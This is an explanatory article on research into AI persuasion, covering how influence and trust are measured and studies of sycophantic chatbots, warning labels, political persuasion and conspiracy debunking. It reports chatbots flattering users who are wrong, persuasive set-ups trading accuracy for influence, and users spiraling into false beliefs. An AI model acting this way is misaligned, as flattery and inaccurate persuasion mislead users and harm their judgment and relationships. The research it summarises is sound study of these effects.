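# AI persuasion and the gap between trust in a chatbot and its influence on beliefs

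## How influence and trust are measured

AI persuasion is the use of conversational AI systems, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to change what people believe, prefer or intend to do. Research on it grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and much of it relies on measuring how much a conversation influences people and what they think of the chatbot afterwards. Trust and influence do not always change together. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat window warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". On average, they trusted the chatbot slightly less than participants who saw no banner, but were not detectably less confident that they had been in the right.

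Influence is the change a conversation causes in a person's belief, attitude or intention. People also change their answers for other reasons, so researchers measure influence against a comparison group. Perceived trustworthiness is how honest, well-meaning and competent users say a chatbot is, and perceived objectivity is how impartial they say its answers are. Both are users' opinions, so a dishonest chatbot can score well on either. A perception-influence gap occurs when users' ratings change but influence does not, or the reverse.

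Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines it more narrowly as the process of altering someone's belief, which excludes attempts that fail. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. A chatbot can strongly influence someone without manipulating them, by giving them good evidence they had not seen, and it can also try to manipulate someone and fail. Epistemic harm is damage to what people believe or how they form beliefs. One suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate users even when they are wrong.

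### The standard experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) follows the usual procedure for measuring influence. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a control group or to a conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of one side of the issue. Conversations lasted between two and ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statement again. The researchers estimated the chatbot's influence, in percentage points, by subtracting the control group's average final rating from the persuasion group's.

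Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference in beliefs between groups to the conversation. If only chance decides who talks to the persuasive chatbot, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, and even traits that nobody thought to ask about. The belief rating taken before the conversation isn't strictly necessary, but analysts use it to adjust for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise.

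Influence is measured relative to a control group, so the result depends on what that group does. The 2025 experiments compared having a persuasive conversation with not having one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group a chat with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, which also cancels out any effect of simply spending a few minutes with a pleasant chatbot. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had no neutral group in its election experiments. It compared two chatbots that argued for opposite sides, so the difference between the groups is the sum of both chatbots' effects. In the Canadian experiment, the share of participants intending to vote for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre ended 9.8 points higher with the pro-Poilievre chatbot than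 with the opposing one. Compared with participants' own answers before the chat, the rise was 7.2 points. In the warning-label experiment of Ibrahim and colleagues, every participant talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the comparison shows how much a banner changes the chatbot's influence but not how large that influence was without it.

Dropout can also distort measures of persuasion. If the participants whom a chatbot irritates are the ones who leave, those who remain will look more persuaded than the original group would have. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, with some signs that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and their main results held.

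### Why a before-and-after change misleads

Measuring a chatbot's influence requires a control group, because people's ratings can change even when nobody tries to persuade them. In an invented example, a researcher recruits only people who rate a policy at 20 or below out of 100. Their average rating is 15 before they talk with a persuasive chatbot and 27 afterward, an apparent gain of 12 points. A second group, recruited in the same way, chats about holiday recipes instead. Its average rises from 15 to 22. The chatbot's influence is the difference between the two final averages, 5 points, which is less than half of the apparent gain.

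The recipe group's ratings moved because people's answers vary from one time to the next. Someone who usually answers 25 may occasionally answer 18, and so be included in a group selected for scoring below 20, while someone who usually answers 18 may be left out after answering 25. When the selected people are asked again, their answers drift back towards their usual ratings. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described over a century ago after finding that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* notes that this drift "can easily be mistaken for a program effect" when there is no equivalent comparison group.

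The error can also hide influence. If enthusiasts start at 90 and would have drifted to 84 on their own, a chatbot that keeps them at 90 has an influence of 6 points, but the before-and-after change is zero.

Two ratings can also differ for reasons other than the chatbot's influence, and one of the most serious is the timing of when people seek help. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* gives the example of a care service for older people whose hospital use fell after they joined. Some may have joined just after a health crisis and would have recovered anyway. Something similar could easily happen with personal advice, since people are likely to consult a chatbot when a quarrel is at its worst and to calm down later whatever it tells them.

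If an experiment includes people of all opinions, regression to the mean mostly cancels out in the overall average, but it reappears when analysts select a subgroup by its starting opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that 48% of participants who initially opposed a stance supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with various human persuaders. The comparison between AI and humans is fair, but the 48% alone is not an estimate of influence, because some of those people would have crossed the midpoint anyway.

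### What trust scales ask

The warning-label experiment measured trust with the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire that the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed for robots. Respondents rate how well each word or phrase describes the machine, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the sixteen items of the original version. Eight concern performance, including "reliable", "predictable", "consistent", "capable", "skilled" and "meticulous", and eight concern character, including "sincere", "candid", "principled" and "has integrity".

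The current version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) has twenty items, with four words for each of five kinds of trust. Reliability and competence make up performance trust, and ethics, transparency and benevolence make up moral trust. Malle and Ullman, in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023), asked people to sort trust-related words into bins. Although using few bins would have been less work, 74% of participants used between four and six. Their groupings pointed to the five kinds of trust.

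The split between performance and moral trust matters because a warning could make a chatbot seem less sincere but no less capable, and a reader told only that "trust fell" would not know which had happened. Some researchers use only half of the scale. *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure* (2023) used the eight performance words to measure cognitive trust and dropped the moral ones, so two papers can both report MDMT scores but measure rather different opinions. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) argues more generally for keeping such scores separate from each other and from people's intention to use a source again, because trust can affect later reliance without being the same thing.

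Perceived objectivity usually gets much less attention. Ibrahim and colleagues measured it with one item, "Rate how objective the AI chatbot's responses seemed in this conversation", on a scale from 1 to 7, and also used one item to measure people's sense of being in the right. A single question is noisier than the average of several, because there are no other answers to offset a slip or an odd reading of the wording. This noise makes a real change look smaller in the standardised units used to compare scales. So if a trust scale with many items shows a fall and a one-item measure of belief does not, part of the contrast may come from the questionnaire. Researchers need to rule out this explanation for a gap between perception and influence.

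Users' impressions of a chatbot's honesty do not necessarily match how it behaves. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Those ratings had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect match).

### Effect sizes and the meaning of "no effect"

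Because one scale runs from 0 to 7 and another from 0 to 100, researchers often convert differences into a standardised effect, d. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people without a warning rate their own rightness at 5.00 out of 7, people with a warning rate theirs at 4.85, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then

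d = (5.00 − 4.85) / 1.5 = 0.10.

Effects of this size cannot be seen in any one person. At d = 0.15, if the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher group would outscore a random person from the lower group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A single experiment gives only an estimate, so the result is reported with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions. Its width depends mainly on the number of people. With 650 in each group, about what Ibrahim and colleagues had, the interval extends roughly 0.11 either side of the estimate. With 100, it extends about 0.28, which is too wide to distinguish most of the effects discussed here from zero.

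If the confidence interval includes zero, the experiment has not detected an effect, but one may still exist. An experiment with twenty participants, for example, would miss all but very large effects. To argue that a warning has no worthwhile effect, researchers must choose the smallest effect that would interest them before they see the data, then show that the interval stays below it. This procedure is called an equivalence test.

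Ibrahim and colleagues count a warning as having no meaningful benefit if the upper end of the interval for the improvement is below their limit of d = 0.15. An interval from −0.06 to 0.10 would meet this criterion. One from −0.03 to 0.20 would be inconclusive because it includes both zero and improvements large enough to matter. One from 0.05 to 0.27 would show that the warning helps, though perhaps only slightly. An interval from 0.02 to 0.12 would show a real effect that is too small to matter. These conclusions depend on the limit, which researchers have to choose because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

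### How large AI persuasion is

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues in experiments published in *Science*. The experiments involved 42,357 people, though reports often give the figure as 76,977, which counts people once for each study they joined. In an average condition, the chatbot shifted opinion by 9.4 percentage points relative to the control group. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the estimate was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. About two fifths of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

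The most persuasive instructions were to supply facts and evidence. Across strategies, chatbots that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to personal data increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. The more persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under the information-heavy instructions and 78% of the time under others.

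Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*, studied candidate preferences, which are probably harder to move. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted for three rounds with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the typical shift at 2–3 points out of 100 and reports that about a third of it lasted a month. By comparison, it gives a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point for the effect of political advertising on vote choices. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (The Star, 2025) reports larger effects abroad, with opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moving by up to 10 points.

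In the American study, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its persuasive instructions only at the end. The result therefore measures the chatbot's influence on people who had been given a reason to trust it. It cannot show how the chatbot would have affected them if they had known about those instructions from the start.

The American result also shows that whether a shift counts as negligible depends heavily on the smallest effect chosen as meaningful. Assuming, for illustration, that candidate ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a limit of d = 0.15 would equal 4.5 points. A shift of 2–3 points would then count as negligible, even though a campaign in a close race would value it highly.

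In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported a study comparing AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The best-performing experts could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and later returned for coaching that let them study the AI that had beaten them.

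| Persuader in the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues | Shift in opinion relative to a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average over the two studies with debaters) | 13.9 |

Speed seems to explain much of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI also had an advantage in raising donations, at least on the day. When asked to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, people gave about 21 pence more after talking with AI than after a neutral chat, and about 7 pence more than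 after a neutral chat when they had talked with a canvasser.

The effects faded, however. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who could be reached again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. These participants had also agreed to a long text conversation for pay, with a median length of 14 minutes in the first study, which is more attention than most political arguments get.

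### Why a gap is surprising

These figures don't show whether people must trust a chatbot for it to change their beliefs. Older research suggests that trust should help a good deal. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed an article on atomic submarines, for example, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students changed their opinions more when they found the source credible. Chanthika Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of such research found that credible sources are generally more persuasive, with exceptions. If this applied straightforwardly to chatbots, a warning that lowered a chatbot's credibility should also lower its influence.

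But when Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again four weeks later, the advantage of the credible sources had disappeared, apparently because people remembered the content but stopped associating it with its source. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that messages people regard well are often the ones that persuade, but that making people regard a message better does not necessarily change their attitudes. Trust and persuasion can be correlated because good arguments produce both. In that case, a banner that lowered trust would not weaken the arguments.

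An experiment that changes how people see a chatbot can come out in four ways.

| | Influence falls | Influence holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratings fall** | Users think less of the chatbot and it moves them less, as the credibility research would predict | Users think less of the chatbot and it moves them as much as before |
| **Ratings hold** | Users think as well of the chatbot as ever but resist its arguments, perhaps because they know the subject better | The intervention has changed neither |

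The top right and bottom left cells are perception-influence gaps, which are harder to establish than they look. "Holds" means that any change is negligible, so it needs an equivalence test, not merely a failure to find a difference. Suppose a warning lowers trust by d = 0.17, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.28, and lowers influence by 0.08, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.19. Only the fall in trust is statistically detectable, but this doesn't establish a gap, because trust and influence could both have fallen by 0.12. To show that a warning changes trust more than influence, researchers have to test the difference between the two changes directly.

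## The view that influence survives distrust

On one view, telling people that a chatbot is biased or flattering changes what they think of the chatbot but does little to reduce its influence on their other beliefs. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister might read that the chatbot tends to side with its users, rate it as less honest, and still become more confident that the sister was at fault. The main evidence comes from two sets of experiments by overlapping teams. The researchers first measured how a flattering chatbot affects people's views of their own conflicts, then tried to reduce the effect with a warning.

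### What flattery does in one conversation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Eleven leading models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

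In a live experiment described in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 Americans recalled a conflict of their own, such as one about excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable.

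People who talked with the flattering version rated their own behaviour 1.03 points further towards "right" on a 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). Their willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75), averaged across three statements that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. They rated the chatbot's answers 0.46 points better, and their trust in it was also higher, by 0.43 points for performance trust and 0.45 for moral trust. They were also more inclined to use it again, which gives developers a reason to keep the flattery.

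The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the 1.03 points combine any increase from the flattering version with any decrease from the disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because participants often read "neutral" replies as tacit approval. Only the flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Trust and influence rose together in this experiment, but not in another from the same paper, in which 801 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written theirs and the other half that an AI had. People who believed they were reading a person's advice rated it 1.09 points higher on moral trust (0.71 to 1.47), 0.56 points higher on performance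 trust and 0.64 points higher on quality. Approving replies made people feel 1.55 points more in the right than disapproving ones did. The researchers detected no difference between the two supposed authors in this effect or in the effect on willingness to repair.

A difference of more than a point in moral trust is large, over twice the gain from flattery in the live chats. But the experiment was less suited to detecting a small discount on AI advice. The interval around the 1.55-point effect runs from 1.21 to 1.88, and a difference between two such effects is harder to estimate than either effect alone.

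One result from the same experiment goes against this view. An approving reply did more to raise participants' sense of being in the right and lower their willingness to make amends when they considered the adviser more objective. The researchers measured perceived objectivity without controlling it, so participants may have called the adviser objective because they had already accepted its advice. But if perceived objectivity does strengthen the effect of flattery, a warning that reduces perceived objectivity should weaken that effect too.

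### What the warnings changed

Ibrahim and colleagues tested such warnings on 2,610 people who recalled the same kinds of conflict. Each person had an eight-turn chat with GPT-4o under the approving instructions. The researchers also told the chatbot not to suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it.

The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner. A second saw the identity label "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw the sycophancy warning quoted earlier, that the chatbot may validate users even when they are wrong. The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence saying that such validation is known to harm users' relationships and well-being.

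The table shows differences from the group without a banner, in standard deviations (d). The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals for the two measures of influence and p-values for the ratings of the chatbot. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the banner had no effect.

| | Identity label | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
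|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | none detected | −0.18 (p = 0.001) | −0.16 (p < 0.001) |
| Performance trust | none detected | −0.11 (p = 0.049) | −0.11 (p = 0.011) |
| Perceived objectivity | none detected | −0.11 (p = 0.035) | −0.11 (p = 0.012) |
| Likelihood of returning | none detected | −0.15 (p = 0.006) | −0.11 (p = 0.010) |
| Quality of answers | none detected | none detected | −0.14 (p = 0.002) |
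| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | none detected | none detected | none detected |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The identity label had no detectable effect on any outcome, although recent legislative proposals on the social use of AI have concentrated on labels of this kind. Both sycophancy warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither detectably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Some of the intervals, however, extend past 0.15, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest.

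A rough comparison of the two live experiments suggests that the warnings undid about three fifths of the flattery's effect on moral trust but only about an eighth of its effect on belief in being right. In the experiment with 800 people, the width of the intervals implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for belief in being right and 1.7 for moral trust. The flattering chatbot therefore raised belief in being right by about d = 0.64 and moral trust by about d = 0.27, compared with the disapproving version. The warnings lowered moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 and belief in being right by 0.08 or 0.09. Even the favourable end of the wider interval for belief in being right, 0.20, is less than a third of the flattery's effect.

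These fractions use the disapproving chatbot as the comparison and would probably be larger against a neutral one. They also support the view less strongly for willingness to repair. Flattery lowered that willingness by only about d = 0.26, and the interval for the shorter warning's effect runs from a slight worsening to an improvement of 0.17, so the warning could have reversed most of the drop or none of it.

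### Why a warning might leave the influence in place

One possible reason is that flattery works through feelings that a warning doesn't change. A banner gives people something to consider when they judge the chatbot, but it may not make them feel less understood or cared for. No banner detectably lowered people's ratings of those feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues connect this with an older marketing study, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), which found that flattery still shapes people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere.

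Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this view in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In an experiment with 391 people, participants felt that a flattering chatbot gave them more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more recognition (d = 0.73) than a neutral one, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. There was no detectable difference in how much useful information they felt they received (d = 0.07). Another 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. This group tended to say that it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Many people therefore seem to choose an adviser for reasons that have little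 to do with its objectivity.

The team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those assigned a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal problems. People with the flattering chatbot became almost as inclined to take such problems to it as to friends and family. In the researchers' statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for about 59% of the difference in this inclination between the flattering and neutral chatbots. Greater certainty did not account for the difference, and people with the flattering chatbot were no more certain of their perspectives than people with the neutral one. The 59% figure concerns whom people want to talk to, so it doesn't establish that feeling understood also makes them think they were right in a quarrel.

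Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues makes it unlikely that a friendly manner is enough. They gave 804 people replies in either a warm, informal style or a machine-like one. The style made no detectable difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends, while replies that approved of them rather than disapproved raised their sense of being right by 2.07 points. If the influence works through feelings, those feelings seem to come from being agreed with, whatever the tone.

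Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may believe a warning without applying it to themselves. A related tendency is the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. According to the banner, the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong. Users who are sure they are right in a quarrel can accept this and still conclude that the chatbot is correct in their case. The lower trust ratings show that people applied the warning to the chatbot they were using, but they may not have reconsidered their own part in the conflict.

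A less promising explanation is that a warning gives people a false sense of understanding how the system works, which other research has linked to greater reliance on AI advice. If this were the main effect, people who saw a warning should have ended up more convinced that they were right than people who saw none. The estimates suggest they were slightly less convinced. The experiment did not measure this false sense of understanding, which could still have cancelled part of a warning's benefit.

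### What a suspicious user still cannot see

Flattery can also mislead people by leaving out information, even when their feelings play no part. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) demonstrated this by asking 557 people to work out the hidden rule for the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot offered another sequence that might help. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits the true rule but doesn't show that the guess is too narrow.

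When the chatbot offered even numbers from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points out of 100. With ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. The results were similar for a version instructed to confirm people's guesses, with which 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points.

The mathematical analysis in Batista and Griffiths assumes a user who doesn't know that the chatbot is choosing examples to suit them. A warning would tell the user this, but they still wouldn't have seen the examples the chatbot left out. Something similar may happen with personal conflicts. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, and a warning banner wouldn't supply that perspective.

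In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) calculated how much knowing about flattery should help a perfectly rational user. The user in their model starts out thinking that, for example, vaccines are equally likely to be dangerous or safe. In each round, the user states a belief, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of news and passes on one. Each piece is alarming with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe.

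Suppose the user says that vaccines seem dangerous. If an impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces at random and it is alarming, the user's belief that vaccines are dangerous should rise from 50% to 60%:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60.

A flattering chatbot that never lies will pass on alarming news whenever at least one of the two pieces is alarming. The chance of that is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if vaccines are dangerous and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if they are safe. A user who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses should therefore move to

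0.84 / (0.84 + 0.64) = 0.57.

Knowing about the flattery removes three of the ten points. The news still carries some information, so this user is right to adjust their belief a little. The danger comes from repetition, because each shift makes the user more likely to express the same belief in the next round.

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often users became at least 99% confident in a falsehood. Users who allowed for the possibility of flattery reached that confidence less often than users who assumed the chatbot was impartial, but they remained vulnerable, even when the chatbot could only state facts. The researchers compare this with a result in economics, in which a prosecutor who chooses evidence strategically can win more convictions even from a judge who fully understands the strategy.

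The simulation had no human participants, and it supports only a moderate version of the view, since knowing about the flattery does reduce its effect. Real cases suggest that people can be worse than the ideal reasoner at resisting flattery they suspect. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, transcripts show that both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy and continued to spiral.

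### Warnings about politics and misinformation

Evidence outside personal advice is more limited. Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) concerns political discussions, where a flattering chatbot can leave people overconfident in what they know. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warning labels did not reduce this effect.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments in which 1,223 people read a misleading article written by AI. The article affected their reasoning whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. Warning people in advance about AI as a source lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A plain disclaimer that AI-generated information may mislead had no effect either. Debunking the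 article's content afterwards did reduce its influence. This would make sense if people need to know what is wrong with a particular claim, which a general warning doesn't tell them.

Steve Rathje and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) shows that flattery can influence political attitudes, but it provides less evidence on whether that influence survives distrust. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o in the first of three experiments, and the second extended this to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, using GPT-5. In Batista and Griffiths's summary, short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic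 afterwards.

The effect seems to depend on how strongly the chatbot flatters. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, and that models explicitly told to flatter or disagree shifted those attitudes only sometimes.

### Whether the influence does harm

Conlon and Schwardmann also object more broadly that even if people cannot resist a flattering chatbot, its advice may do them more good than harm. The researchers gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty that economists often study, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, or what a company will earn. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision either alone or after talking for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a version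 that the researchers had instructed to flatter more.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, with about 62% of the considerations it raised favouring the user's existing leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, which closed around a fifth of the roughly one standard deviation gap between the two sides without a chatbot. If people had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, they should have moved further apart, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted this divergence. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

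With the more flattering version, 77% of the considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the benefit disappeared, leaving the two sides about as far apart as people who had not talked with a chatbot. The extra flattery therefore influenced decisions only by cancelling what people would otherwise have learned. Participants also rated the more flattering version as slightly less useful, whereas participants in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment preferred flattery. The two findings are compatible, since people may prefer agreement to condemnation and still find too much agreement unhelpful.

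Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to chatbots expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts. Consistent with this, frequent AI users moved closer together than infrequent ones. This explanation challenges the view that influence survives distrust, because it implies that ordinary users already discount flattery without any banner. However, the evidence for discounting is indirect, because the experiment did not vary what people knew about the chatbot's bias.

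The objection also weakens the evidence on personal conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann note that comparing a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one cannot show whether talking to AI leaves people worse off than not talking to it. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. Some of the 1.03-point difference in the live experiment may therefore have arisen because the disapproving chatbot persuaded people that they had behaved badly.

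Ordinary chatbots may not be a harmless baseline on matters of opinion. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a default chatbot with flattering and objective versions. The share of people who changed their opinion did not differ detectably, but people who talked with the objective version moved further towards disagreeing with the statement discussed than those who used the default one. Users did not rate the default version detectably differently from the flattering ones.

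Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage where people's identity is at stake, and cite politics and conflicts between people as likely examples. Moral content alone doesn't seem to make flattery more harmful, since the benefit in their moral tasks was not detectably smaller than in the others. A more plausible factor is how much relevant information the chatbot has. It can explain how an investment works or calculate a tax bill, so people can learn something even from slanted advice. When a user asks about a quarrel with a sister, it usually has only the user's account.

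## The view that arguments persuade whoever makes them

A second view of AI persuasion is that chatbots influence people mainly by giving them evidence and reasons, so people's opinions of the chatbot should matter little. If a chatbot has relevant information, people may be right to change their minds whatever they think of it, just as a geometry proof is still valid when a liar presents it. A warning about bias could then lower people's trust in the chatbot without changing its influence, and without anyone making a mistake.

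The most detailed evidence comes from research on belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought counterevidence could hardly change. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that short conversations with AI substantially reduced it. The arguments might have caused the reduction, but people might also have deferred to a machine they thought neutral, or become less defensive because the conversation was patient and friendly.

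### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments designed to separate these explanations, with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it. An AI model condensed the belief into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after talking with a chatbot. The experiments included only people whose starting rating was 50 or higher, and the average starting rating was above 80.

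In the standard version, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue each participant out of the belief over three rounds, and told participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". Each other version changed one feature.

| Version | People | Average fall in belief (points) | Started above 50 and ended below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | | | |
| Standard conversation | 333 | 10.9 | 16.5% |
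| Announcement that the AI will try to persuade | 132 | 9.1 | 14.8% |
| Debate between the person and the AI | 131 | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Shorter answers | 137 | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| No facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | | | |
| Standard conversation | 336 | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 364 | 11.8 | 16.8% |
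| Conversation on an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 | 1.5% |

In the first experiment, the researchers used two more groups to test whether the fall came from how they measured belief. One group rated the belief before explaining the evidence for it, and their ratings fell by 10.3 points. The other rated a summary that left out their evidence, and their ratings fell by 13.3 points.

Removing facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The chatbot in that version still said that the theory was false, but its instructions barred counterevidence, alternative explanations and appeals to logic, so it used analogies and sympathy instead. For example, it told one believer in the Illuminati that running the world would be like organising a potluck dinner for thousands of guests. Part of the 3.8-point fall in belief was probably not due to the chatbot's influence, since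 belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted about firefighters, pets or the medical system. If belief drifted down by the same amount in the first experiment, the chatbot without facts had about a quarter of the standard effect.

Neither length nor warmth explains the difference. The chatbot without facts wrote 829 words per conversation on average, while the version with shorter answers wrote 588 and reduced belief more than three times as much. The chatbot without facts also did about as much to build rapport as the standard one, according to an AI model that rated the opening messages. The chatbot that only informed people did far less to build rapport but reduced belief about as much as the standard one.

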